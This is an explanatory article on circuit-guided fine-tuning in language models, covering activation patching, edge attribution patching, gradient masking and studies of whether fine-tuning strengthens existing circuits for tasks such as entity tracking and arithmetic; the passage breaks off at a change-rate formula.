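# Circuit-guided fine-tuning: training only the components behind a specific capability

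## What does it mean to fine-tune only a circuit?

Circuit-guided fine-tuning trains a language model further but changes only the parts responsible for one skill. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text, runs it on examples of some task, and adjusts all its weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that determine what it computes) so that its answers improve. In the circuit-guided version, researchers first look for the few parts that do addition, say, or keep track of which object is in which box. They then train those parts and leave the rest unchanged. They hope to improve the model on the task about as much as ordinary fine-tuning would, with less damage to its other abilities.

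The search for a circuit uses methods from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. For example, *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and "42 nothing 34 is equal to". A model that can add continues the first sentence with 76, while the second contains no sum. The sentences differ in only one word, so any difference in the model's internal computations comes from changing that word.

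### Inside the model

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but whatever one layer adds to it, every later layer can use. At the end the model converts the stream at the last token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. After "42 plus 34 is equal to", the right answer should have the highest one. (Llama 2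 splits numbers into single digits, so strictly this is the logit of the 7.)

Each layer contains an MLP and attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all, and each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from. The model multiplies the stream at the current token by the query matrix and the stream at each token so far by the key matrix. The better a token's key result matches the query result, the more weight that token gets. The value matrix then extracts information from the tokens with high weight, and the output matrix adds it to the stream at the current token. In the example, a head working at the last word, "to", might give most of its weight to "42" and "34" and add information from them to the stream at "to".

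The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately, using several thousand neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by the strength of its response. Once the heads have brought a 42, a 34 and a plus into the same token's vector, the MLPs can turn them into 76.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, with each head run separately using its own slice of the output matrix. This is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the heads' results are stacked and multiplied by one large matrix. Circuit-guided fine-tuning depends on this equivalence because it lets a researcher switch off one head, replace its output, or train it without changing the other heads' weights. Any part that can be treated separately in this way is a component, whether an attention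 head, an MLP layer, or a single MLP neuron.

A circuit is a set of components, sometimes with the connections between them, that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for some behaviour. The paper's own circuit has 26 attention heads and lets GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For fine-tuning, the nodes matter more than the edges because the weights belong to the nodes. An edge means that one component reads what another adds to the residual stream, and it has no weights of its own to train.

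### Finding a circuit and checking it

The basic tool is activation patching, which means replacing a component's output on one input with its output on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a short recipe for it. To apply it to the sums, we first run the model on "42 nothing 34 is equal to" and save every component's output. We then run the model on "42 plus 34 is equal to", but replace one head's output with the saved one and let the rest of the model continue from there. If the logit of the right answer drops, the head was supplying something needed for the addition. We repeat this for every head and MLP.

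One can also patch the other way, putting the clean "plus" output into the corrupted "nothing" run to see whether the addition comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not equivalent. Corrupting shows which components are necessary, while restoring shows which are sufficient. Suppose two heads both pass on the plus sign and either one is enough. Corrupting one at a time in the clean run changes nothing, so a researcher would miss both, but restoring either in the corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads together, restoring them one at a time misses them.

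Patching also finds only components whose outputs differ between the two inputs. If a head copies "42" forward regardless of the next word, its output is the same on both sentences, so swapping one output for the other has no effect, even if the sum depends heavily on that head. Finding it requires another contrast, such as "42 plus 34" against "57 plus 34". Any list of "addition components" therefore depends on which corrupted sentence was chosen.

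A head may affect the answer directly, or only through a later head that uses its output, and ordinary patching cannot separate the two. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates them by letting the swapped output reach only one destination. Zhang and colleagues use the final answer as that destination. They swap one component's output, hold all the others at their values from the "plus" sentence, and score the component by the relative change in the right answer's logit, averaged over many pairs.

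Patching takes a separate run for each component or edge tested, and even GPT-2 small, with only 144 heads, has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of patching each edge. It computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of how wrong the answer is), which gives the change in the loss per small change in the receiving component's input. It then multiplies this gradient by the difference in the sending component's output between the two sentences. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all edges.

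The estimate fails where the loss is flat. When the model is already quite sure of 76, a slight nudge to a head's output hardly changes anything, and the gradient is close to zero, even if replacing the whole output would ruin the answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over several points between the two sentences. Their method is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, and it scores the edge from component u to component v as

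score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ, for k = 1, …, m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted sentence, z and z′ without a subscript are the token vectors of the two sentences as they enter the model, L is the loss, and the derivative is with respect to the input of v. Hanna and colleagues set m to 5, so the model runs on five blends of the two sentences' token vectors, from four parts "nothing" and one part "plus" to pure "plus". On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG matched the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain EAP, though real patching, which is slower, sometimes beat both. The same formula can score whole heads and MLPs if a component replaces the edge, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it this way.

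Both the estimate and the patching it approximates need a corrupted sentence that lines up with the clean one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) states this requirement for the whole EAP family. Such pairs are easy to construct for sums but hard for text such as product reviews. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) wanted circuits for judging sentiment in ordinary text, so in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* they compared each head's output with its average over a balanced set of examples instead of using a corrupted sentence.

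Learned component masks take a different route. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) gives every component a weight between 0 and 1 and lets gradient descent adjust these weights, with the model itself frozen, until interventions on the selected components have the effects the researchers asked for. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, use a version in which a component with mask value m has its output multiplied by 1 + m, so that a fully selected component counts double. The loss to minimise is

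L = −(logit of the wanted token − logit of the unwanted token) + λ Σ m

For the sum, the wanted token might be 76 and the unwanted one 8, the result of subtracting. The last term adds a penalty of λ for each selected component, which keeps the selection small. This kind of mask identifies components that would help if strengthened, while patching identifies those whose loss would hurt most, and the two sets can differ. The mask's criterion is arguably more relevant when choosing which components to train.

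Whatever the method of search, the result needs checking, and the usual checks run in opposite directions. A knockout disables the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. Faithfulness measures what remains when only the circuit is active. Nur'aini and colleagues define them by accuracy:

faithfulness = 100 × (accuracy with only the circuit active) / (accuracy of the full model)

knockout = 100 × (accuracy of the full model − accuracy with the circuit disabled) / (accuracy of the full model)

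If a model gets 80 of 100 sums right, and still gets 72 right with everything outside the circuit disabled, faithfulness is 90%. If it gets only 20 right with the circuit itself disabled, the knockout score is 75%. Disabling a component usually means fixing its output at an average value rather than at zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average as a constant.

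Both numbers need careful interpretation. Knockouts can understate a component's role because other components can take over its work. Wang and colleagues, for example, found backup heads that copy names only when the regular heads are knocked out. Faithfulness is relative to the model's own performance, so a circuit that gets 10 sums right is perfectly faithful if the full model also gets 10 right, even if both are poor at addition. Papers also calculate faithfulness differently. Hanna and colleagues measure it from the model's score on corrupted inputs rather than from zero, so scores of 85% in two papers may not be comparable.

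### From a list of components to trainable weights

Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning does this for every weight in the model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the standard cheap alternative. It freezes an original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

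W + BA

and only B and A receive training. (In practice a constant scales the product.) If W is 4,096 by 4,096 it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, the example size in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports a cut in trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. LoRA limits the form a change can take. It has no view on where in the model the change should go, and people commonly attach it to the same matrices in every layer.

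Circuit fine-tuning does the opposite. It lets the chosen weights change in any way at all and holds the others still. The device for this is gradient masking. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, write it as

gradient for head h ← mₕ × gradient for head h

where mₕ is 1 if the head is on the list and 0 if not. A weight whose gradient is always zero stays put. Since software normally stores the matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large block, the mask has to cut out the right slices of each block. (The optimiser needs watching too. Many training set-ups include weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step whatever their gradient, and a mask on the gradient alone does not stop that.) The frozen components go on working throughout. The model computes its answers with all its parts, in training and afterwards, and the chosen heads learn in the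 company of the others.

Each attention head in Llama 2 7B has four matrices of 4,096 by 128, or about 2.1 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained 32 of the model's 1,024 heads. That is 3% of the heads, but their 67 million parameters are only 1% of the model's 6.7 billion. The share of components trained and the share of parameters trained can differ much more when a circuit includes MLPs, because one MLP layer in this model has about 135 million parameters, as many as 64 heads.

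| What is trained in Llama 2 7B | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 8 on all query and value matrices | 4.2 million | 0.06% |
| 1 head | 2.1 million | 0.03% |
| 32 heads | 67 million | 1.0% |
| 32 heads and 3 MLP layers | 473 million | 7% |
| All 1,024 heads | 2.1 billion | 32% |
| Everything | 6.7 billion | 100% |

The percentage of components trained differs from the percentage of parameters trained, and papers vary in which they report. Nur'aini and colleagues trained an average of 62.75 of the 512 heads in a small Llama model. That is 12% of the heads but only 2.4% of the parameters, including the normalisation weights they also trained. Prakash and colleagues report that their smallest update trained 1.59% of components, but almost all the components they count are single neurons, which are much smaller than heads. LoRA can train far fewer parameters than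 circuit fine-tuning. In Nur'aini and colleagues' comparison, it trained 0.069% of the parameters, about a thirty-fourth as many.

### What the method assumes and how to test it

Prakash and colleagues base their method on two earlier findings, that a skill depends on a small number of components and that training improves mechanisms the model already has. Other versions of circuit fine-tuning rely on much the same findings. If both hold, training only the circuit should give most of the benefit of training the whole model.

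There is good evidence that skills are concentrated in a few components, but how few depends on how one counts. Wang and colleagues describe their 26 heads as 1.1% of GPT-2 small because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence. For training, the relevant figure is 26 out of 144 heads, or 18%, since a head has the same weights at every position. They also left all the MLPs active, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Even a perfect map of the components behind a skill would not prove that those components are the best ones to train. If a model is poor at arithmetic, the cause might be a head that feeds the circuit poor information, or the solution might be to train components that so far contribute nothing.

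*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) supports the claim that training improves what is already there. It found that largely the same circuit tracks objects in boxes before and after fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) objects that studies of this kind chose tasks the models could already do. The objection has force because the usual procedure for finding circuits, as described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), starts by selecting a behaviour the model performs well, whereas people mostly fine-tune models on tasks the models do badly. A model may instead learn a task by recruitment, which means repurposing components from outside the circuit. When it learns mainly this way, freezing everything outside the circuit prevents the changes that would help.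 Nur'aini and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own method, which adapts an ability the model already has and cannot build one from scratch.

A fair test of circuit fine-tuning compares it with full fine-tuning, LoRA, and a random-component control. Full fine-tuning shows how much accuracy is lost by restricting training to the circuit. LoRA requires no knowledge of circuits, so it shows whether finding the circuit was worth the effort. The random-component control applies the same training to an equal number of components chosen at random, and it tests the theory most directly. Training any 1% of a model will usually disturb the rest less than training all of it. If 32 random heads learn to add as well as the 32 heads from the circuit, and do as little harm, then the benefit comes from training few weights, not from finding the right ones. Details of the set-up can bias all three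 comparisons. For example, Nur'aini and colleagues drew their random heads only from outside the circuit. They also gave every method the same learning rate, which keeps the conditions equal but may suit one method better than another.

Much of the case for the method depends on three outcomes other than accuracy on the trained task. Data efficiency is how many examples the model needs, such as whether it can learn addition from fifty sums when full fine-tuning takes five thousand. Generalization is how far the improvement extends beyond the training examples, for instance from "42 plus 34" to three-digit numbers or a word problem about bottle caps. Forgetting is the loss of performance on other tasks, which researchers can measure by testing the model before and after training with questions unrelated to addition, such as general-knowledge questions.

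## Does fine-tuning strengthen mechanisms the model already has?

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms a model already has comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which studied models that had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning, not training restricted to a circuit. Prakash and colleagues found the circuit for one skill in the original model, then checked whether the fine-tuned models used it too.

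The skill is entity tracking, which means remembering what a text has said about each thing in it. Every prompt lists seven boxes, each labelled with a random letter and holding one object, and ends with an incomplete sentence about one of them. A three-box version might be "The key is in Box K, the lamp is in Box M, the shoe is in Box R. Box M contains the", where the next word should be "lamp". Guessing among seven objects gives 14% accuracy. The list puts each object before its box label, while the final sentence puts the label first, so that the model can't find an earlier "Box M contains the" and copy the next word.

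The original model is Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B, with the same 1,024 heads. Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations between people and chatbots. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on computer-generated arithmetic problems using LoRA, and FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same problems by updating every weight. None of the three was fine-tuned on box questions, but Goat and FLoat both answer 82% of them correctly, compared with 66% for Llama-7B and 67% for Vicuna. The study tries to explain why training on arithmetic would help a model answer questions about boxes.

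### How Llama-7B finds the right box

Prakash and colleagues used path patching, starting from the answer and working backwards. For each of 300 prompts they made a noise prompt with different objects, labels and question. They then patched each path with outputs from the noise prompt and scored it by

score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

where p is the probability of the right answer. The most negative scores mark the most important paths. The heads that affect the answer directly became group A, and further rounds of the search added groups B, C and D. Since information flows in the opposite direction, the mechanism is easier to follow from D.

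Group D, the structure readers, has 5 heads. They work at the first mention of the label, the "M" in "the lamp is in Box M", and collect information from that part of the list. Group C, the position detectors, has 20 heads, which work at the second "M", in the question. They attend to the first "M" and pick up what the structure readers left there. Group B, the position transmitters, has 7 heads at the last word, "the". They attend to the "M" in the question and copy the position information across. Group A, the value fetchers, has 40 heads, also at the last word. The transmitters' output goes into the value fetchers' queries, so they attend to the object at the right position and add "lamp" to the residual stream. (One sentence in the paper gives the names of B and C in the opposite order, but its appendix has them this way round.)

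A simpler test supports the idea that the model uses this route. Accuracy fell when the researchers stopped the last word from attending to the label in the question or to the correct object, but not when they blocked its attention to a randomly chosen earlier word.

The number of heads in the circuit depends partly on the researchers' choice of cutoff, since path patching ranks heads but doesn't set one. They kept 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. This total counts a head once for each group it belongs to, and four heads belong to more than one. Training this circuit would therefore mean training 67 distinct heads, which make up 6.5% of the model's heads and about 2% of its parameters.

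In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues traced a similar circuit, with the same four groups, in CodeLlama-13B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. But the groups are less uniform than their names suggest. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues retested the 40 value fetchers on 500 new examples. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in at least half the examples. One head did so in 17% of cases, and in 66% its output favoured a wrong object from the list. Llama-7B gets a third of these questions wrong, so no head should score 100%, but many of the 40 are poor fetchers or do something else.

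### What the heads pass along

A head at the last word could carry the object itself ("lamp"), the label ("M"), or the place in the list ("second"). On a single prompt, all three lead to the same answer. Prakash and colleagues told these apart by patching heads with outputs from another prompt, designed so that each kind of information would produce a different word.

Suppose the model is reading the list of key, lamp and shoe, and the question is about Box K, so that the right answer is "key". The other prompt puts a coin in Box A, a rope in Box B and a fork in Box C. Only its question changes from one design to the next:

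| Design | Question in the other prompt | Answer if the patched heads carry this information |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What is in Box B? | "rope", which the first prompt never mentions |
| Label | What is in Box M? | "lamp", the object in the first prompt's Box M |
| Position | What is in Box C? | "shoe", which is third in its list, as the fork is in the other |

For each group and each design, the researchers trained a component mask to select the heads that produced the predicted word when patched. All 40 value fetchers carried the object. In the earlier groups, 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carried position. Patching the structure readers didn't produce the predicted word in any of the designs, so their name is based only on where they attend. These results suggest that the model sends something like "second item" to the last word, and the value fetchers look up that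 item.

"Position" here seems to mean a count of the items in the list. Adding irrelevant text before the list barely affected the transmitters, while adding an extra box and object at the start of the list interfered with them. But position is only part of the explanation, since patching the transmitters produced the predicted word at most 38% of the time across eleven variations of this test.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) make the same criticism of the 2024 result and give a reason. They tested nine models and found that relying on position works well at the two ends of a long list but badly in the middle. With 20 items, position accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle positions, where the models also relied on the label and on a direct pointer to the object. All nine models had already been instruction-tuned, so these experiments cannot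 show whether fine-tuning changes how much models rely on each mechanism.

### The same heads inside the fine-tuned models

To test whether the fine-tuned models use the circuit, the researchers took the list of 72 heads from Llama-7B and left only those heads and the MLPs active in each model. They also searched for circuits from scratch in Goat and FLoat separately, and ran each one in all four models. The table gives accuracy on 500 prompts.

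| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Random heads alone | Goat's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Llama-7B's circuit scores 0.73 inside Goat and 0.72 inside FLoat, higher than the full Llama-7B model, so the same heads do the job better after arithmetic training. They also appear to do it in the same way. When the three patching designs were repeated on the fine-tuned models, each group carried the same kind of information as before, and the value fetchers delivered the right object more reliably. The random heads are a weak control because a model with over 90% of its heads disabled usually fails to name any of the objects, which is why their scores are below the 14% expected from guessing.

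The paper reports faithfulness of 89% for Goat and 88% for FLoat, and concludes that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism. These percentages overstate the evidence, because most of the accuracy they measure was there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, from 0.66 to 0.82. With only the original circuit active, Goat shows 7 of those points and FLoat 6, so more than half the gain depends on heads outside the circuit.

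The circuits found from scratch in Goat and FLoat support the same conclusion. Each has 175 heads, counted the same way as the original 72. In each model, 54 of the 72 reappear in the same group and the other 121 places are new, so the overlap is looser than the paper suggests when it calls these circuits roughly a superset of the original. Some heads also change groups. For example, five of Llama-7B's value fetchers are among Goat's position transmitters. If this counts as strengthening, it also involves recruiting many new heads.

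It is hard to say how much recruitment occurred, because the researchers started with 90 candidate heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each arithmetic model. Some of the growth therefore comes from their choice of cut-off.

In the last column of the table, Goat's circuit scores 0.77 inside the original Llama-7B, with no weights changed. Disabling the other heads is enough to gain 11 of the 16 points. The additional heads in Goat's circuit must already have been able to help, and some of the disabled heads were probably hurting performance. Prakash and colleagues suspect "negative heads", which push the model away from the right answer. FLoat's circuit reaches only 0.69 in Llama-7B, so the effect depends heavily on which heads stay on. This result is arguably better evidence than the faithfulness scores that the ability was already there. It is less encouraging for circuit fine-tuning, because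 training only the original circuit cannot suppress a harmful head outside it.

### Moving improvements from one model to another

To find which step of the mechanism had improved, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one input, whereas ordinary activation patching uses one model and two inputs. They ran Goat on a prompt and saved the outputs of one group of heads. Then they ran Llama-7B on the same prompt, replaced those heads' outputs with Goat's, and let the rest of Llama-7B continue from there. They repeated the procedure using FLoat in place of Goat.

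Patching the value fetchers' activations from Goat, the fine-tuned model, into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to Goat's level. Patching the position transmitters also gave a large improvement. Evidently the two models still encode objects and positions in much the same way. If fine-tuning had given Goat its own encoding, Llama-7B would have been unable to use the patched activations.

The value fetchers are the last step, so their output already contains the benefit of everything before them. If the transmitters send a clearer position, unchanged value fetchers will attend to the right object more often, and copying their output into Llama-7B will copy that benefit too. The experiment therefore does not show that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers, or that one could have trained them alone. The patched heads also came from the larger circuits. Of the 56 heads patched from Goat,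 at least 29 are not among Llama-7B's value fetchers.

Finding where an improvement is stored requires copying weights between models instead of outputs. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for instruction following, such as obeying a request to answer in capital letters. They copied the weights of individual heads and MLP neurons from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version, and compared the results with those from copying outputs. Copying outputs mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly identified MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling the middle-layer heads ruined performance, but copying their tuned weights into the base model recovered little of it. These heads seem to collect and pass on a signal that other components produce.

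Entity tracking may be different, but Prakash and colleagues did not rule out that the improvement began in an MLP, because they studied only attention heads and assumed that all the MLPs took part. This matters for circuit fine-tuning because the components where a gain becomes visible may not be the ones whose weights need to change.

### How far the finding reaches

The study covers one task, entity tracking, and one base model. The fine-tuning data had nothing to do with boxes, so entity tracking improved as a side effect. Training on the task itself puts more pressure on the model to change how it does the task. Studies of this case, using tasks the model was initially bad at, found that training rewired connections.

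The side effect may be narrow. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) retested FLoat on the older version of the boxes task, which Prakash and colleagues had adapted. In this version, instructions can change the boxes' contents, for example by moving an object to another box. When nothing changed the box in question, FLoat scored 89% and Llama-7B 98%. When something did, FLoat scored 5.9% and Llama-7B 4.3%, and neither beat a baseline that guesses from the objects mentioned together with the box. Differences in the prompts could explain the conflict with Prakash and colleagues' result. Kim and colleagues included two worked examples, and their list has the same word order as the question, so a model can answer the easy cases by copying. Still, the 72-head circuit is for looking up an item in a fixed list, and arithmetic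 training does not seem to have made the model better at following changes.

The claim that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms may fit some kinds of fine-tuning better than others. As a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained LoRA versions of three models on 12 tasks, then had each base model answer using the fine-tuned model's cache. Habits such as always replying in German mostly carried over, and Loos and Eberle suggest that in these cases fine-tuning acts like a learned instruction that activates an ability the base model already had. Skills such as converting sentences into a formal structure mostly did not carry over, because they depended on the fine-tuned weights when the model wrote the answer.

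The skills could still rely on mechanisms the model already had. In the boxes task, the value fetchers and transmitters both work at the last word, just as the model produces its answer. If fine-tuning improved their weights, that improvement would not carry over through a cache of earlier tokens either, even though the mechanism is old. So the experiment supports the claim for habits but does not settle it for skills.

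### Has anyone trained only this circuit?

Prakash and colleagues studied models after ordinary fine-tuning, which could also change heads and other weights outside the circuit. Their finding makes it plausible that training the circuit alone would work, and Prakash later built a training method on that finding. But nobody appears to have tested this directly by training only the 67 heads in Llama-7B and seeing how close the model gets to 0.82.

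The nearest experiment uses newer models. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, wanted small "student" models to learn entity tracking from a larger "teacher", a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on Goat's arithmetic data. They used path patching to find the entity-tracking heads in students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Then they froze everything else and trained the students to give the teacher's answers. For the larger student this meant about 11% of the heads. (Heads in Llama 3 share key and value matrices in small groups, so the training also altered some heads outside the circuit.)

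| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| All weights, on the teacher's answers | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Circuit heads only, on the teacher's answers | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Circuit heads only, also imitating the teacher's heads | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| All weights, on arithmetic | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison. Training only the circuit heads improved the smaller student by 5 points, compared with 7 for full training, and the larger student by 5 points, compared with 6. This is good evidence that training the circuit alone can produce most of the improvement, at least for students that start at around 70%.

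In the fourth row, the training also rewarded each circuit head for producing representations similar to those of a matching head in the teacher. The result beats full training on the teacher's answers, but full training didn't use the teacher's representations, so the advantage may come from this extra information and not from the choice of heads. Wadhwa and colleagues ran a control that randomised which teacher head each circuit head was trained to match, and it scored 0.63 with the larger student. This control still trained the circuit's heads. They did not train an equal number of randomly chosen heads, so any 11% of heads might have done about as well. They also did not compare the method with LoRA or measure forgetting.

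The last row shows the original observation again in newer models. Ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic, with no boxes in the training data, matched the best circuit training for the smaller student and slightly outperformed it for the larger one.

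## When does fine-tuning change the circuit itself?

Llama-7B's original entity-tracking heads worked better after arithmetic training, but more than half of the gain in entity tracking depended on other heads. One difficulty was that nobody knew beforehand exactly how Llama-7B tracked objects. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by studying small transformers whose abilities they had built in themselves.

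### Old abilities under a wrapper

They built some of these models with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, and trained others from scratch on strings generated by a formal grammar. In the main experiment, the model first learns to count letters (almost always a's in one version), and fine-tuning then teaches it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string has exactly one more b than a's, so the model can take a shortcut by counting the a's as before and adding one.

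Models that had hardly ever counted b's took the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability to count a's and g adds one. In models fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and weakened the new skill. Models with more early practice at counting b's learned to count them properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings didn't have exactly one more b than a's.

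Next they trained the models on a's again. Models with plenty of early practice at b's recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn a's. The paper's summary describes revival after "only a few gradient steps", which fits the models with early practice much better than those that had learned the shortcut.

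The same test on models that write short stories gave weaker evidence. These models had been trained to include plot twists and were then fine-tuned not to. Two of the three fine-tuning methods left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so their quick return during retraining is unsurprising. The third method cut twists to 12%, the same rate as in a model that had never been trained on them. After 30 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 44% or 56% of stories from the models fine-tuned with the third method, depending on the learning rate, and in 31% of stories from the model with no earlier training on twists. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of only 16 stories. If so, the difference is between seven or nine stories and five.

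Fine-tuning sometimes altered the old computation. The Tracr model originally attended only to a's, and it still did after most kinds of fine-tuning. Its attention changed when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut.

Unlike strengthening, a wrapper leaves the old mechanism intact but no better than before. The new behaviour comes from a small addition, often in the later half of the model. If the wrapper's neurons lie outside the original circuit, circuit fine-tuning would freeze the parts that ordinary fine-tuning uses.

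### Stronger heads, and heads that reverse

Fine-tuning literally strengthens a circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned the model on the task its 26-head circuit performs, which is to answer "Mary" when a sentence names John twice and Mary once. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name, and searched for the circuit again after different amounts of training.

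| Passes through the data | Full model | Circuit found at that point, alone | Part due to heads outside the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.1 | none |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

After three passes, the original heads supply about 9.3 of the circuit's 11.5, three times what they supplied before. More heads join the circuit later, but the new heads contribute less and less. This supports the strengthening view much better than entity tracking does.

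Chhabra and colleagues trace the gain to several changes. Name mover heads, which copy the right name, attend less to the repeated name. Some new heads take on roles that existing heads already had. One backup head begins to copy names even when the regular heads are working, and its direct contribution rises from 0.4 to 1.8. Oddly, negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit, also get stronger, even after long training.

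The task leaves little room for anything except strengthening, though, because GPT-2 small already picks the right name about 98% of the time, according to Wang and colleagues in their circuit analysis of fine-tuning. A logit difference of 3.55 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and a difference of 11.56 makes it about 100,000 times as likely. The table mostly shows growing confidence in answers that were already right.

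A second task gives weaker evidence of strengthening. GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and its score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to earlier ones. After fine-tuning, the full model scored 95%, but the circuit that Chhabra and colleagues found in it scored 84% alone, about the same as GPT-2 small before fine-tuning. They count this as another case of strengthening, although the circuit does not account for the improvement.

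Training the model for five passes on wrong answers, such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Mark", lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −11.06. The change was mostly in the original circuit. Name movers that used to copy the other person's name now copied the repeated one. The negative name movers also reversed, and began to suppress the repeated name. Another group, which normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name, lost nearly all its influence. So fine-tuning can reverse the function of a circuit's components without replacing them.

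Retraining on correct sentences restored the heads' original roles, and the resulting circuits were 95% and 96% faithful after two kinds of corruption. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity and attribute it to the inertia of the pretrained model. But the same sentences also strengthen the same heads in an untouched GPT-2 small, so a simpler explanation may be that training on these sentences strengthens those heads whether or not any of their old role survived the corruption.

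### Tasks the model cannot yet do

Wang and colleagues wanted tasks with more left to learn, and chose arithmetic that their models did badly. Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, got 18.3% of additions and subtractions within 300 right. Full fine-tuning raised this to 79.2%. To follow the circuit during training, they fine-tuned the model (mostly with LoRA), saved it at regular checkpoints, ran EAP-IG on each one, and kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores. Then they calculated a change rate:

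change rate = (100% / n) × Σₜ (number of changes from checkpoint t to t + 1) / S₀, for t = 0, …, n − 1

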